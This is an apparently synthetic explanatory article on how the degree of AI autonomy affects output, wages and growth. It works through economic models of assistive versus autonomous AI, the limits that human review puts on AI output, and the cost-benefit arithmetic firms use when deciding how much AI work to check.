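# How the Degree of AI Autonomy Affects Productivity and Economic Growth

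## What AI autonomy means in economics

An AI system's degree of autonomy is how much of a task it carries out without a person directing, approving or checking its work. Autonomy matters to economics because human time is scarce, while firms can keep adding compute, the hardware and running time that AI systems use. If every AI system needs a person to oversee it, the number of people limits how much work AI can do. A system that works alone does not have that limit, though it may have others.

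Economic studies usually compare the two ends of the autonomy scale. Assistive AI, which some writers call a tool, a co-pilot or non-autonomous AI, contributes only through a person who uses it. Autonomous AI, also known as an agent or a co-worker, completes work by itself and so can count as a worker.

Researchers study three main questions about AI autonomy. Does an economy produce more when AI can work alone than when it can only assist people? Does human oversight, meaning the time people spend directing, approving, checking and correcting AI, limit output? And could autonomous AI permanently raise the growth rate, rather than raise output only once?

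### One job, three arrangements

In customer service, for example, AI can work with different degrees of autonomy. With a suggestion tool, a worker reads the customer's message, then edits and sends a reply that the software proposes. An agent that needs approval reads the message, looks up the order and writes the reply, but a person must accept the reply before it is sent. An agent that nobody checks sends its reply straight to the customer.

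| Arrangement | Who produces the reply | Human minutes per query | Queries per worker in an eight-hour shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | Worker | 10 | 48 |
| Suggestion tool | Worker, with AI drafts | 8 | 60 |
| Agent, a person approves each reply | AI | 2 | 240 |
| Agent, nobody checks | AI | 0 | Staff time sets no limit |

The same AI model could be used in all three AI arrangements. The increase from 60 queries to 240 comes from a change in what the worker does, not from a better model. In the last row, the number of queries the firm handles this way depends on the number of customers, the price of compute and the damage from wrong replies, which can be large. The two minutes of approval are a verification cost, meaning the worker time needed to check that AI output is right, and a firm that drops this check no longer catches the errors.

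### Capability, automation and autonomy

People often confuse capability, automation and autonomy. Capability is what the AI can do, automation is which tasks it takes over from people, and autonomy depends on how much human time each completed task still needs. In the last two rows of the table, capability and automation are the same because the AI writes the reply in both, but human time falls from two minutes to none.

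Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, argue that developers can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capability. A highly capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while a weak one can have a great deal, as in their example of a program that can only call a calculator but runs all day in the background unsupervised. They grade agents by whether the user acts as an operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer.

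Such scales are older than modern AI. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for rating the risks of agents that firms build for their own use, traces them to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remotely operated undersea machines. It also adopts the five roles of Feng and colleagues. In its summary of the upper two, an approver hears from the agent only in specified risky situations, and an observer can only monitor. In the example, the worker using the suggestion tool is an operator, while the unchecked agent has at most an observer. A firm that approves every reply is therefore running its agent well below the approver level. It could move up by having the agent ask for approval only in certain cases, such as when a refund exceeds a set amount.

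Usage data support the distinction between autonomy and capability. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined sessions of Claude Code, its programming agent, and timed how long the agent worked before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The median was about 45 seconds. For the longest 0.1% of runs, the time nearly doubled between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. Run times did not jump when new models came out, and Anthropic infers that users were granting less autonomy than the models could already handle. The company acknowledges that run time is a rough measure, because a better model may finish the same work sooner and users may be setting harder tasks. Still, if capability alone drove autonomy, the new releases should have had some visible effect on run times.

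Economic effects are difficult to forecast from test results. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions and metrics, most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks. A benchmark score gives the share of test tasks a system can finish, but the staff time a firm will still spend on each task depends on the firm's rules, its liability for mistakes and how far its managers trust the system.

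*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, classifies each performance of a task as either augmentation, where AI makes a worker more productive, or automation, where AI does the work outright. The share of AI use that is automation is one of the main inputs to the paper's model. In Anthropic's version for the general public, *What will our economic future look like?*, the corresponding question is "How much does AI do by itself?", labeled "autonomy". This two-way split is good enough for many purposes, but a reply that AI writes and a person approves doesn't fit either category well, because the AI did the work and the worker's time is still part of the cost.

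In *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, Ide and Talamàs (2023) distinguish autonomous AI, which can pursue work on its own as well as give advice, from non-autonomous AI, which can only advise. Their example of autonomous AI in customer support is Klarna, a payments company that they described in May 2025 as having automated over 700 customer service roles. Their non-autonomous example is a conversational assistant that suggests replies to human support staff in real time. They note that most actual uses lie between these extremes, and they expect real effects to fall between the predictions for the two cases.

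### Where the tool and agent debate came from

The argument over autonomy began among people worried about the safety of advanced AI, and economists joined it later. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, introduced the idea of "tool AI" in 2011. According to the encyclopedia entry *Tool AI*, Karnofsky agreed that an artificial general intelligence acting as an agent would be dangerous but thought it was unnecessary to build one. The model was Google Maps, which computes and displays a route but leaves the driving to the user. On this view, a tool and an agent can both start by working out which action would best serve some aim. The tool then presents the answer to a person, while the agent carries it out.

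The independent researcher Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, replied that agents would outcompete tools for two reasons. The first is that agents are faster because they don't have to wait for a person. Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, holds that as the other steps of a process get faster, the slowest step takes up more of the total time. If human oversight takes half the time needed to reach a trading decision, improving the trading program can at most double the overall speed. The better the AI, the more the firm gains by removing the person. The second reason is that acting makes a system more intelligent, since an agent can choose which data to collect, which experiments to run and how long to compute.

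Gwern adds that an agent can match any tool because it can always decline to act. This requires an agent that has learned when not to act, which is a large assumption given that people check AI output because they doubt it. The speed argument is harder to rebut. In the customer-service example, the agent drafts in seconds and approval takes two minutes, so human approval accounts for nearly all the remaining time. Gwern also expects regulation and fear of rare disasters to slow the adoption of agents, while commercial pressure to adopt them persists.

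In *The Hopium Wars*, the physicist Max Tegmark (2024) argues that tool AI can deliver almost everything people now hope for from AI in medicine, energy, education and transport, and that general intelligence would add too little to justify the risk of losing control of it. But Tegmark defines tool AI as AI that people can control and that helps them reach specific goals, and counts self-driving cars as an example. A car with no driver is autonomous in the economic sense, because no human time goes into each trip. Tegmark and Gwern therefore disagree less than their vocabulary suggests, since Gwern classifies AI by whether a person carries out the action, while Tegmark classifies it by whether people keep control of the system. A society could follow Tegmark's advice and still let many narrow systems work unattended, and so get much of the gain in speed that Gwern describes.

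*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, takes up the same dispute and puts a figure on the economic stakes, which neither essay does. It estimates how much faster an economy would grow with autonomous AI than with assistive AI alone.

A newer argument for assistance has less to do with safety. The economist Gabriel Unger and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan contend that AI research focuses too much on replacing workers and neglects systems designed to work with them. They observe that in many products with a "human in the loop", the person gives an instruction at the start and inspects the result at the end. They would rather have people steer the work throughout. Their proposal implies that reducing human time is not always better, since some of that time may improve the result. Experiments are needed to test whether the improvement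 justifies the labor cost.

### How economists measure the gain

A production function is a formula for the output that given inputs can yield: so many ovens and so many bakers make so many loaves. Sytsma uses a common one,

Y = K^α × (A × L)^(1−α),

where Y is output, K is capital such as machines and buildings, L is labour, A is the level of technology and α is capital's share of output, roughly one third. With that value, doubling labour alone raises output by about 59 percent, and doubling labour and capital together doubles it. Assistive AI can enter such a formula only by making people more productive, through A. Autonomous AI can also add to L, which otherwise grows no faster than the human workforce. Much of the theory about autonomy follows from that one difference.

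Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per combined unit of labour and capital, and its growth is the usual measure of technical progress. If a call centre answers 10 percent more queries with the same staff and computers, its TFP has risen by 10 percent. For a whole economy, Korinek and colleagues approximate the gain from AI by multiplying four numbers. In their middle scenario for 2030, labour receives 0.6 of national income, AI affects 0.30 of workers' tasks, people and firms use it 0.40 of the times those tasks are done, and each use lowers cost by 0.45 on a logarithmic scale, or about 36 percent. The product is 0.032, a rise in TFP of about 3 percent.

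In this calculation, a cost saving of a given size raises TFP by the same amount whether AI automates a task or helps a person do it. Autonomy can raise TFP only by changing one of the four numbers, for instance by cutting the two minutes of approval from the cost of each reply, or by letting a firm use AI on queries it had no staff to supervise. Automated tasks also require more capital, so GDP rises much more than TFP. In the same scenario, GDP ends up 8.3 percent higher than it would have been without AI.

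The elasticity of substitution describes how easily one input or task can replace another. Two brands of petrol are almost perfect substitutes, while a left shoe cannot replace a right one. When the elasticity is below one, the scarce input limits total output. Korinek and colleagues set the elasticity between tasks at 0.5, but note that estimates range from below one to above one. At 0.5, output only doubles in an economy of two equally important tasks if AI makes one unlimited and the other stays fixed. The fixed task is then a weak link, because it is hard to improve and hard to do without. For example, a support centre that replies instantly is still held back if one overworked person handles the refunds.

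### Levels and growth rates

A level effect raises output once, while a growth effect permanently raises the rate at which output grows. Over a few years the two can look alike. Suppose AI makes an economy that grows by 2 percent a year 10 percent more productive, evenly over a decade. Growth runs at about 3 percent for those ten years and then returns to 2 percent. If AI instead raises growth to 3 percent permanently, the first decade looks the same, but after 50 years output is about 63 percent higher than it would have been at 2 percent growth, and the gap keeps widening.

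*Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (Moll and Imas, 2026) answers "probably not" and recommends first asking how much richer a country will be in 15 years, then working out the growth rate. Output must grow by about 4.7 percent a year to double in 15 years, and by 16.6 percent a year to rise tenfold. At the 2 percent now usual in rich countries, output rises by about 35 percent in 15 years, so even a rate of 4 or 5 percent would be a drastic change.

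Level effects are easiest to mistake for growth effects in research. In the model of Korinek and colleagues, a lasting increase in research effort speeds up technological progress only temporarily, because each further proportional gain in knowledge is harder to find than the last. In their most extreme scenario, research input in 2030 is about 32 percent higher than it would be without AI, but the stock of ideas is only 0.6 percent higher. If research input stayed 32 percent higher, the stock of ideas would rise by about 10 percent over decades and then grow at its old rate. Growth would stay higher only if research input kept growing faster, which a human workforce alone cannot sustain for long.

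## Why output is higher when AI can work alone

Autonomous AI can add to the number of workers, while assistive AI can only make existing workers more productive. In a 2025 paper in the *Journal of Political Economy*, Ide and Talamàs model how this difference affects output and pay. They find that an economy produces more when AI can work alone, but that autonomous AI mainly benefits the most knowledgeable people, while assistive AI mainly benefits the least knowledgeable.

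The model covers knowledge work, such as handling customer queries, drafting contracts and designing products. Much of the knowledge behind such work comes from experience and is hard to write down, so someone who has it must spend time applying it, and the time available limits output.

### Workers and solvers

In 2000, the economist Luis Garicano introduced the underlying model, which did not include AI. Each person has one unit of working time and a level of knowledge, z, between 0 and 1. Every job contains a problem whose difficulty is unknown in advance and equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A person solves the problem if their knowledge exceeds its difficulty, so z is the share of problems that person can solve alone. A solved problem yields one unit of output, and an unsolved one yields nothing.

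People can work alone or join a firm with two layers. In such a firm, workers take on the jobs and bring the problems they cannot solve to a more knowledgeable colleague, the solver. Each request costs the solver an amount of time h, whether or not she knows the answer. A worker with knowledge z gets stuck on a share 1 − z of jobs, and so uses h × (1 − z) of the solver's time. One solver can therefore support

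n(z) = 1 / (h × (1 − z))

workers, a number known as her span of control. If h is one half, she can support two workers who solve nothing by themselves, four who solve half their problems, or about 13 who solve 85 percent. Each worker on the team ends up producing as much as the solver's knowledge allows, because every problem she can solve gets solved.

Ide and Talamàs illustrate the model with an economy in which h is one half and every level of knowledge is equally common. Without AI, the most knowledgeable 24 percent of people become solvers and the rest become workers. Output averages 0.69 per person, compared with 0.5 if everybody worked alone, because experts don't have to spend time on easy problems. Pay ranges from 0.36 for the least knowledgeable person to 1.58 for the most knowledgeable.

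### Adding AI to the model

All AI agents in the model have the same knowledge, z_AI, which is below 1. Each agent needs one unit of compute, which is the amount that lets it do as much in a given period as a person with the same knowledge. Firms rent compute at a market price, r.

An autonomous agent can do anything that a person with knowledge z_AI can do. It can take on jobs alone or with help from a human solver, or it can act as a solver for human workers. An assistive agent can only act as a solver. The amount of compute is the same in both cases, so any difference in results comes from that restriction.

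The model also assumes that compute is so abundant relative to human time that there are more agents than people can usefully work with. In the example with z_AI at 0.85, about 2.2 agents per person are enough for this. There are also more jobs than people and agents together can take on.

To assess whether abundant compute is realistic, Ide and Talamàs cite an estimate from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, in a December 2024 version of the paper. METR estimated that an hour of work by a technical graduate corresponded to about 191,000 tokens, the small chunks of text that language models process. At the highest price then charged for OpenAI's GPT-4o, 10 dollars per million tokens, that came to less than two dollars. Machine time was therefore cheap, but it was not as good as human time, because the models of the time completed only about 30 percent of the tasks that people did.

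### What one more unit of compute adds

When compute is abundant, firms have already paired people with AI agents wherever doing so is profitable. An additional autonomous agent therefore works alone. It solves a share z_AI of its problems and adds z_AI to output. An additional assistive agent needs someone to advise, but everyone who wants advice from AI already has it, so the agent is idle and adds nothing to output.

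Autonomous compute therefore rents for z_AI, the amount it can earn by itself, while assistive compute is free because some of it is always left over.

When AI can only assist people, much of an economy's compute can go unused. With assistive AI at 0.85, about 73 percent of people in the example work with an AI adviser. Each adviser serves at least two people, so the economy needs only 0.23 agents per person. If it has three agents per person, more than nine tenths of its compute is idle. Applying the paper's formulas to the whole population gives an output of 0.87 per person, about a quarter more than without AI. If the same three agents can work alone, output is 3.26 per person. Doubling the compute to six agents per person raises output to 5.81 if AI can work alone, but leaves it at 0.87 if AI can only assist.

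Output is higher when AI can work alone mostly because more jobs get done. Assistive AI improves the work on jobs that people were already doing, so people's time still limits the number of jobs, whereas autonomous AI takes on jobs that nobody had time for.

An AI system that is useless as an assistant can still raise output by working alone. In the example, nobody takes advice from an AI that solves less than 36 percent of problems, because people are better off asking human solvers. An autonomous agent that solves 30 percent of problems would still add 0.30 to output for every unit of compute.

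### Who gains and who loses

Firms in the model compete until they make no profit, so pay is what remains of a firm's output after it has rented its compute. For people who work with an AI adviser, this gives

pay = z_AI − r / n(z).

The least knowledgeable people can solve nothing alone. When h is one half, two of them share one AI adviser, and if z_AI is 0.85, they produce 1.7 between them. An autonomous adviser costs 0.85 to rent, because it could produce that much on its own, so each person keeps 0.425. An assistive adviser costs nothing, so each person keeps 0.85.

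The most knowledgeable person, who can solve every problem, instead earns more with autonomous AI than with assistive AI. She can supervise about 13.3 autonomous agents, which bring her the 15 percent of problems that they cannot solve. Together they produce 13.3, the agents cost 11.3, and she keeps 2. Assistive AI cannot do routine jobs for her, so she has to hire human workers, who can now earn 0.85 with free AI advice. That leaves her with about 1.24, less than she earned before AI existed. In the paper's chart, the pay curve for autonomous AI likewise starts below the curve for assistive AI and ends above it.

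Her pay of 2 does not depend on how good the autonomous AI is, as long as z_AI is below 1. It equals n(z_AI) × (1 − z_AI), which is always 1/h. A better agent needs help less often, so she can supervise more agents, but she adds less to the work of each, and the two effects cancel exactly. If z_AI reaches 1, the AI can solve everything and she has nothing to add. Ide and Talamàs show that she is then worse off than without AI.

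The table gives results for the two levels of AI knowledge that the paper illustrates. The averages apply its formulas to the whole population.

| | Pay of least knowledgeable | Pay of most knowledgeable | Average pay | Output from one more unit of compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.36 | 1.58 | 0.69 | – |
| Assistive, z_AI = 0.425 | 0.425 | 1.56 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Autonomous, z_AI = 0.425 | 0.27 | 2.00 | 0.76 | 0.425 |
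| Assistive, z_AI = 0.85 | 0.85 | 1.24 | 0.87 | 0 |
| Autonomous, z_AI = 0.85 | 0.425 | 2.00 | 0.71 | 0.85 |

The weaker autonomous AI makes the least knowledgeable people poorer than without AI. It competes with them for routine jobs, and the best solvers switch to supervising it, leaving less knowledgeable solvers to help the human workers. Only people with knowledge above 0.48 gain from it. With the stronger autonomous AI, people below 0.63 gain because they can get good advice, people above 0.95 gain because they can supervise AI agents, and those in between lose.

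Ide and Talamàs prove that the main pattern holds beyond these particular numbers. As long as compute is abundant and z_AI is below 1, total output is strictly higher with autonomous AI than with assistive AI. People near the bottom of the knowledge scale do at least as well with assistive AI as with autonomous AI or no AI, and strictly better once the AI is good enough for anyone to want its advice. People near the top do better with autonomous AI, although the single most knowledgeable person may earn the same either way. Assistive AI also leaves some people worse off, mainly solvers whose advice now competes with free advice from machines.

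### Output against inequality

The paper concludes that a government deciding how much autonomy to allow AI must choose between higher output and lower inequality. It compares pay, and ownership of compute widens the gap further. With assistive AI, compute earns nothing and all income goes to people who work. With autonomous AI at 0.85 and three agents per person, the owners of compute receive 2.55 of a total of 3.26.

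In this example, a rule that limits AI to assisting people would raise workers' average pay if the AI is strong and lower it if the AI is weak. With the stronger AI, average pay is 0.87 if AI can only assist and 0.71 if it can work alone. With the weaker AI, average pay is 0.70 if AI can only assist and 0.76 if it can work alone, because the weaker AI's advice helps few people but the work it does alone is still useful to experts.

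A government could also reduce the trade-off by allowing autonomy and taxing the proceeds. With three agents per person, a tax of about 6 percent on compute income would cover the gap in average pay. The tax would not reduce output in the model, where the amount of compute is fixed. In practice, it would discourage some investment in compute, and the money would have to go to the people who lose from autonomy.

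Ide and Talamàs argue that their model explains two sets of findings that seem to conflict. In experiments with AI assistants, including a well-known one in customer support, the least experienced workers usually gain the most, which fits the model's account of assistive AI. Data on job postings show fewer openings for low-level office jobs and more for executives after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, which fits its account of a weak autonomous AI.

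The second match is doubtful. ChatGPT was a chat assistant when it came out, so the match holds only if firms already regarded it as a substitute for junior staff. Hiring also fell for other reasons in those years. Both sets of findings concern who gains from AI, so neither tests the claim that autonomy raises total output.

### How much of the result follows from the set-up

In the model, the result that output is higher when AI can work alone follows almost directly from the assumptions. An autonomous agent can do everything an assistive agent can do, and can also work alone, so any plan for the economy that is possible with assistive AI is also possible with autonomous AI. Markets in the model are efficient, which means that they reach the plan with the highest output, so adding options can never lower output. It raises output whenever one of the new options is worth using, and putting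 idle agents to work is worth it as long as they solve any problems at all.

The paper's ranking of the two kinds of AI is thus its least informative result. The size of the gap in output and the effects on pay are harder to predict, and they depend on assumptions that critics can challenge.

One such assumption is that each solved problem has a value of one, however many others the economy has already solved. If AI could work alone only in some kinds of job, the value of those jobs would fall as agents did more of them, and each additional agent would raise output by less than 0.85.

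The model also treats compute as free, but building and powering computers uses resources, and nobody would build three agents per person only to leave most of them idle. A fairer comparison would subtract the cost of compute in both cases, which would shrink the advantage of autonomy but usually not eliminate it. Finally, the model covers a single period, so the gain it describes is in the level of output rather than its growth rate.

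### If compute or work is scarce

The idle-compute argument fails when compute is scarce. If the economy in the example had only a handful of agents with knowledge of 0.85, firms would use all of them as solvers, because an agent adds about 1.0 to output in that role and would produce only 0.85 alone. A ban on autonomous work would then not reduce output, since no firm would want to use AI that way. The ban would start to reduce output once there were enough agents to fill the useful advisory roles.

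The first few agents of a weaker AI, with knowledge of 0.425, are best used for routine jobs under an expert, where each adds about 0.58 to output. Assistive AI can't do these jobs, so restricting AI to assistance lowers output even when there are only a few agents. Ide and Talamàs report that their results extend to much scarcer compute, with some qualifications.

In a 2024 version of the paper, Ide and Talamàs consider the opposite case, an economy with fewer jobs than agents to do them. Some compute then stands idle even if it is autonomous, so its price falls to zero and an extra unit adds nothing to output. Everyone who knows less than the AI loses their job, which is 85 percent of people in the example with z_AI at 0.85. The income that compute used to earn goes to whoever owns the opportunities to produce, such as a firm with customers to serve. Total pay may be lower than it was before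 AI.

Garicano (2025), in *Discussion of AI in the Knowledge Economy*, argues that autonomy matters most once compute is free. Autonomous AI would then replace most people, while assistive AI would give nearly everyone similar pay. As long as there is more work than compute can handle, he expects very capable AI to end up as a co-pilot whether or not it is autonomous, because human time is scarce and compute has a price.

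Garicano is right that the danger to jobs is far greater in the second case, but in the example autonomy still matters in the first. As z_AI approaches 1, the least knowledgeable person's pay approaches 0.5 with autonomous AI and 1 with assistive AI. The two economies may organise work in similar ways, but pay still differs widely. Output does too, because the assistive agents that nobody needs still produce nothing.

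### If AI makes mistakes that nobody notices

In the model, a failed attempt produces nothing and does no harm. Real mistakes can be expensive, as when a support agent promises a refund that the customer is not owed or a contract leaves out a clause. In the example, an agent working alone gets 85 percent of its jobs right. If each wrong answer also does c times as much damage as a correct answer is worth, the agent contributes 0.85 − 0.15c per job on average. This is negative when c exceeds about 5.7, and autonomous work then lowers total output.

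A firm that had to pay for the damage would switch such agents off, and output would be no lower than with assistive AI. If customers or outsiders bear the damage instead, the firm has a reason to keep the agents running. The efficiency argument then no longer holds, because it assumes that everyone can see what they are buying and that firms do not impose costs on others.

The span-of-control formula also no longer holds if mistakes go unnoticed. The top expert can supervise 13 agents only because each one asks for help when it is stuck. If the agents could not tell when they were stuck, she would have to check every answer. If a check took as long as a request for help, she could supervise only two agents. Raising their success rate from 85 to 100 percent would add 0.3 to output, less than the 1 she could produce by working alone. Unless mistakes were costly, supervising AI would not be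 worth her time, and she would no longer earn 2.

### If AI is only partly autonomous

Most real AI systems fall between the model's two kinds. How much the gains shrink for these systems depends on what "partly autonomous" means.

AI might work alone on some jobs and only assist on others. If there is plenty of autonomous work, surplus agents can move to it, and each can still add as much as z_AI to output. A modest range of fully autonomous jobs could then produce much of the gain in output, at least until the value of that work began to fall.

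Non-autonomous AI could also mean AI that does most of every job but always needs some help from a person. The 2024 version by Ide and Talamàs uses this definition. Each problem requires some human knowledge that the AI lacks, so the AI can start any job but never finish one alone. This resembles the customer-service agent whose replies a person must approve.

Everyone becomes a supervisor of AI, and with h = 1/2 each person can supervise two agents. Output averages 1.72 per person, about twice the 0.87 with AI advisers. Pay is n(0) × max(z, z_AI), which ranges from 1.7 for everyone who knows no more than the AI to 2 for the most knowledgeable person. At this level of AI knowledge, everyone earns more than without AI, and everyone except the single most knowledgeable person also earns more than with fully autonomous AI.

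Under this definition, keeping a person involved in each job lowers output somewhat but makes pay high and nearly equal. This is because human help is essential and scarce, while compute beyond two agents per person is idle and therefore free. Total output is well below the 3.26 that three fully autonomous agents per person would produce.

How much human help AI needs matters as much as whether it needs any. If each job took 5 percent of a person's time instead of half, one person could look after 20 agents. An economy with three agents per person could then keep all of its agents busy and get nearly all the gain from autonomy, with a person still involved in every job. With 30 agents per person, a third of the agents would again be idle.

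## How human checking limits output, and when firms stop checking

In most real work, unlike in Ide and Talamàs's model, an AI agent cannot reliably identify which of its answers are wrong, so anyone who wants to catch the errors has to read the correct answers too. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models firms that give their workers AI. In the model, nobody can see whether a piece of AI output is right before reviewing it, so workers set aside the same review time for every project. Checking time therefore depends on how much a firm's agents produce, not on how often they are wrong.

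### The oversight ceiling

Suppose a firm runs N agents that each produce a items a day, and its reviewers have H hours a day between them. If they review a share r of the items and each review takes t hours, the firm can release

output = min(N × a, H / (r × t))

items a day. The second term is the oversight ceiling.

Suppose a firm's AI agents each prepare 20 simple tax returns a day, and its one reviewer works 8 hours and needs 12 minutes per return. If she reviews every return, she can review 40 a day. Two agents keep her fully busy, and a third adds nothing to output, however good or cheap it is. If she reviews one return in ten, the limit rises to 400 a day and the firm can use 20 agents, but nine tenths of the returns go out unreviewed.

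Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, studies institutions such as patent offices and courts, and expresses the same limit as a condition that the number of items multiplied by the review time per item must not exceed the time reviewers have. Beyond that limit, reviewers either skip some items or read each one less carefully. Naito cites evidence that patent examiners get fewer hours per application when they are promoted, and that they then search less and grant more patents, which are less valid on average. An overloaded review team may therefore keep output up and let quality fall, which is harder for an outsider to notice than a backlog.

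Hiring more reviewers raises the limit on output, but Naito shows that if the workload grows by a constant percentage each year, it only postpones the point at which reviewers are overloaded. At 30 percent growth, doubling the number of reviewers postpones the overload by 2.6 years. Even a permanent 95 percent cut in the workload postpones it by only 11.4 years. To keep up, reviewing capacity would also have to grow by 30 percent a year, which is difficult if reviewers take years to train.

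This argument concerns places where anyone can submit work, such as a patent office, which cannot stop people from filing applications. A firm decides how many agents to run, so limited human checking usually leads it to produce less than it could, rather than to build up an ever-growing queue.

### Amdahl's law for a single task

Amdahl's law, which Gwern used to argue that agents would outcompete tools, gives a similar limit for a single task. If AI makes a share f of the work s times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the whole task becomes faster by a factor of

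speedup = 1 / ((1 − f) + f / s).

*Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), a paper on AI in chip design, gives an example in which writing the design takes a fifth of the total time. An AI that writes 20 times faster speeds up the whole job by a factor of only 1.235, and an infinitely fast one would speed it up by a factor of 1.25.

Human review can make the actual speedup from AI much smaller than headline figures suggest. OpenAI announced that leading models could do the tasks in GDPval, its test of professional work, roughly 100 times faster than human experts. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, calculates that if an expert reviews every output, review time alone limits the speedup from GPT-5 to 3.6 times, even if the model never makes a mistake. The GDPval paper estimates a speedup of only 1.12 to 1.39 times when the expert also redoes the work that fails. A more accurate model would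 get closer to 3.6, but could not exceed it unless reviewing also became faster.

*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) describes a case that Amdahl's law does not cover, in which a firm uses AI to do more routine work in the same time. Gustafson's law describes the same choice in computing. It assumes that people with more processors take on bigger problems instead of finishing the same ones sooner. The extra work avoids the limit only if it needs little extra human time. The tax firm gains nothing from it as long as each additional return needs another 12 minutes of review.

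Some delays would remain even without people. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) compared how long teams of AI agents and single agents took to finish the same job. When most steps depended on earlier ones, adding agents saved almost no time. Even when the agents could do most of the work in parallel, the speedup was well below the maximum Amdahl's law allows.

### Fan-out: how many machines one person can run

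Robotics researchers have studied this problem for over twenty years. In 2004, Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, proposed a formula for the number of robots that one person can operate:

fan-out = activity time / interaction time.

Fan-out is the number of robots one person can run at once. It equals activity time, which is how long a robot works usefully after an instruction, divided by interaction time, which is how long the person needs to deal with it. A driver steers for almost the whole time a car is moving, so the fan-out is about one and nobody can drive two cars at once. A factory robot may need a day to set up and then run for months, so its fan-out is much higher. A tax agent that takes 24 minutes to prepare a return that takes 12 minutes to review has a fan-out of two, which matches the ceiling formula.

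Interaction time includes noticing which robot needs help, remembering what it was doing and working out a solution, as well as giving commands. Olsen and Wood expected noticing and remembering to take longer as the number of robots grows, so the simple ratio is too optimistic for large fleets. Beyond some point extra robots add no output, and they can reduce it if they still need the operator's attention.

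Trust also affects how long people leave robots unattended. Olsen and Wood found that their simulated robots could run alone for much longer than they did in actual use. Users stepped in early when they expected a problem, and gave the robots short tasks because they did not trust them with long ones.

Researchers still use the formula. *FleetScape* (2026), which presents a system for supervising drones, used it to choose fleet sizes for its study. Each drone needed attention about every 263 seconds, for 5 to 51 seconds depending on the problem. These timings imply that one pilot can handle roughly 9 to 12 drones.

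*Reverse to Advance* (2026) reports that robots practising tasks such as handling a test tube needed less human help, with 21 to 45 seconds in runs lasting 17 to 41 minutes. Ten of these robots would occupy one operator for 8.5 to 31 percent of the time, although, according to the paper, such averages don't limit how many robots might need help at once.

### Queues and rework

When several machines need help from the same operator at once, all but one have to wait. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, simulated one operator supervising several drones. Including waiting times cut the predicted number of drones one operator could handle by up to 67 percent, mainly because operators lost track of what was happening and were slow to respond. Even in a highly automated system that involved the operator only in exceptional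 cases, the number fell by 36 percent.

A firm that promises quick answers must keep its reviewer's workload well below full capacity, because waits grow sharply as she gets busier. If returns arrive at random and some take longer to review than others, a standard formula for the average wait is t × u / (1 − u), where t is the average review time and u is the share of time that the reviewer is busy. With 12-minute reviews, a return waits 12 minutes if she gets 20 a day, 108 minutes if she gets 36, and nearly four hours if she gets 38. At 40 a day, her full capacity, the queue grows without limit.

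Mistakes lower the limit further. If a fifth of the returns fail each review and go back to the agent, each accepted return takes 1.25 reviews on average, and the reviewer passes 32 a day instead of 40. If she instead repairs the faulty ones herself, at 30 minutes each, she passes fewer than 27. A more accurate AI can bring the number back to 40 at most.

### When a check is worth its cost

Unless the law requires it, a firm does not have to check everything. A check is worthwhile when

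p × d × L > c,

where p is the probability that an item is wrong, d is the share of errors that a check catches, L is the loss from an error that gets out, and c is the cost of the check.

The tax reviewer catches 80 percent of errors, and each check takes 12 minutes of her time, which costs 15 dollars. Each uncaught error costs 500 dollars. If 5 percent of returns are wrong, a check prevents an average loss of 0.05 × 0.8 × 500 = 20 dollars, which is more than the check costs. At 2 percent, it prevents a loss of only 8 dollars. The break-even error rate is 3.75 percent. This assumes that correcting an error costs nothing. Any correction cost should be subtracted from L.

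The rule can mislead a firm that is short of reviewers, because each check then also costs the firm the earnings from other returns it cannot release while the reviewer is busy. The table assumes that the firm earns 50 dollars per return before the costs of checks and errors, that 5 percent of returns are wrong, and that the firm has plenty of customers. It leaves out the cost of running the agents.

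| Arrangement | Returns released per day | Errors that get out | Daily earnings after checks and losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer checks every return | 40 | 0.4 | $1,200 |
| One reviewer checks a random tenth | 400 | 18.4 | $10,200 |
| Ten reviewers check every return | 400 | 4 | $12,000 |
| One reviewer checks the riskiest tenth | 400 | 8.8 | $15,000 |

At this error rate, checking a return is worth more than it costs. But a firm with one reviewer earns far more by leaving most returns unchecked than by producing only as many as that reviewer can check. If it could hire nine more reviewers at the same pay, it would earn more by hiring them and checking every return. Firms may therefore stop checking because they cannot hire enough reviewers, even when the AI is not accurate enough to justify stopping.

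The last row assumes that software can pick out the tenth of returns that contains 70 percent of the errors. In that group, 35 percent of returns are wrong, so each check prevents a loss of 140 dollars on average. Fewer than 2 percent of the other returns are wrong, so checking one prevents an average loss of less than 7 dollars. In this example, choosing what to check therefore matters more than having ten times as many reviewers.

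Some firms already work this way. *Business Compromise Detection with Agentic AI and LLM-driven Knowledge Discovery* (2026) describes a fraud-detection system that makes routine decisions by itself. People review only some of the accounts that the company manages closely, where wrongly accusing a real business would do the most damage. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends leaving low-risk, reversible actions to automated rules. It also recommends capping each reviewer's workload and slowing or pausing agents when reviewers fall behind.

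### How long to check, and when to stop

A reviewer can also decide how long to spend on each item. Lijo models checking as a search in which finding an error takes five minutes on average, if there is one to find. In the paper's example, an error takes 10 minutes to repair if the reviewer finds it and causes 600 minutes of work later if she doesn't. Checking is then worthwhile only if the AI's error rate is above

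p* = 5 / (600 − 10), or about 0.85 percent.

Above that rate, the best checking time is 5 × ln(p / p*) minutes. This is about 12 minutes if the AI is wrong 10 percent of the time and less than one minute if it is wrong 1 percent of the time.

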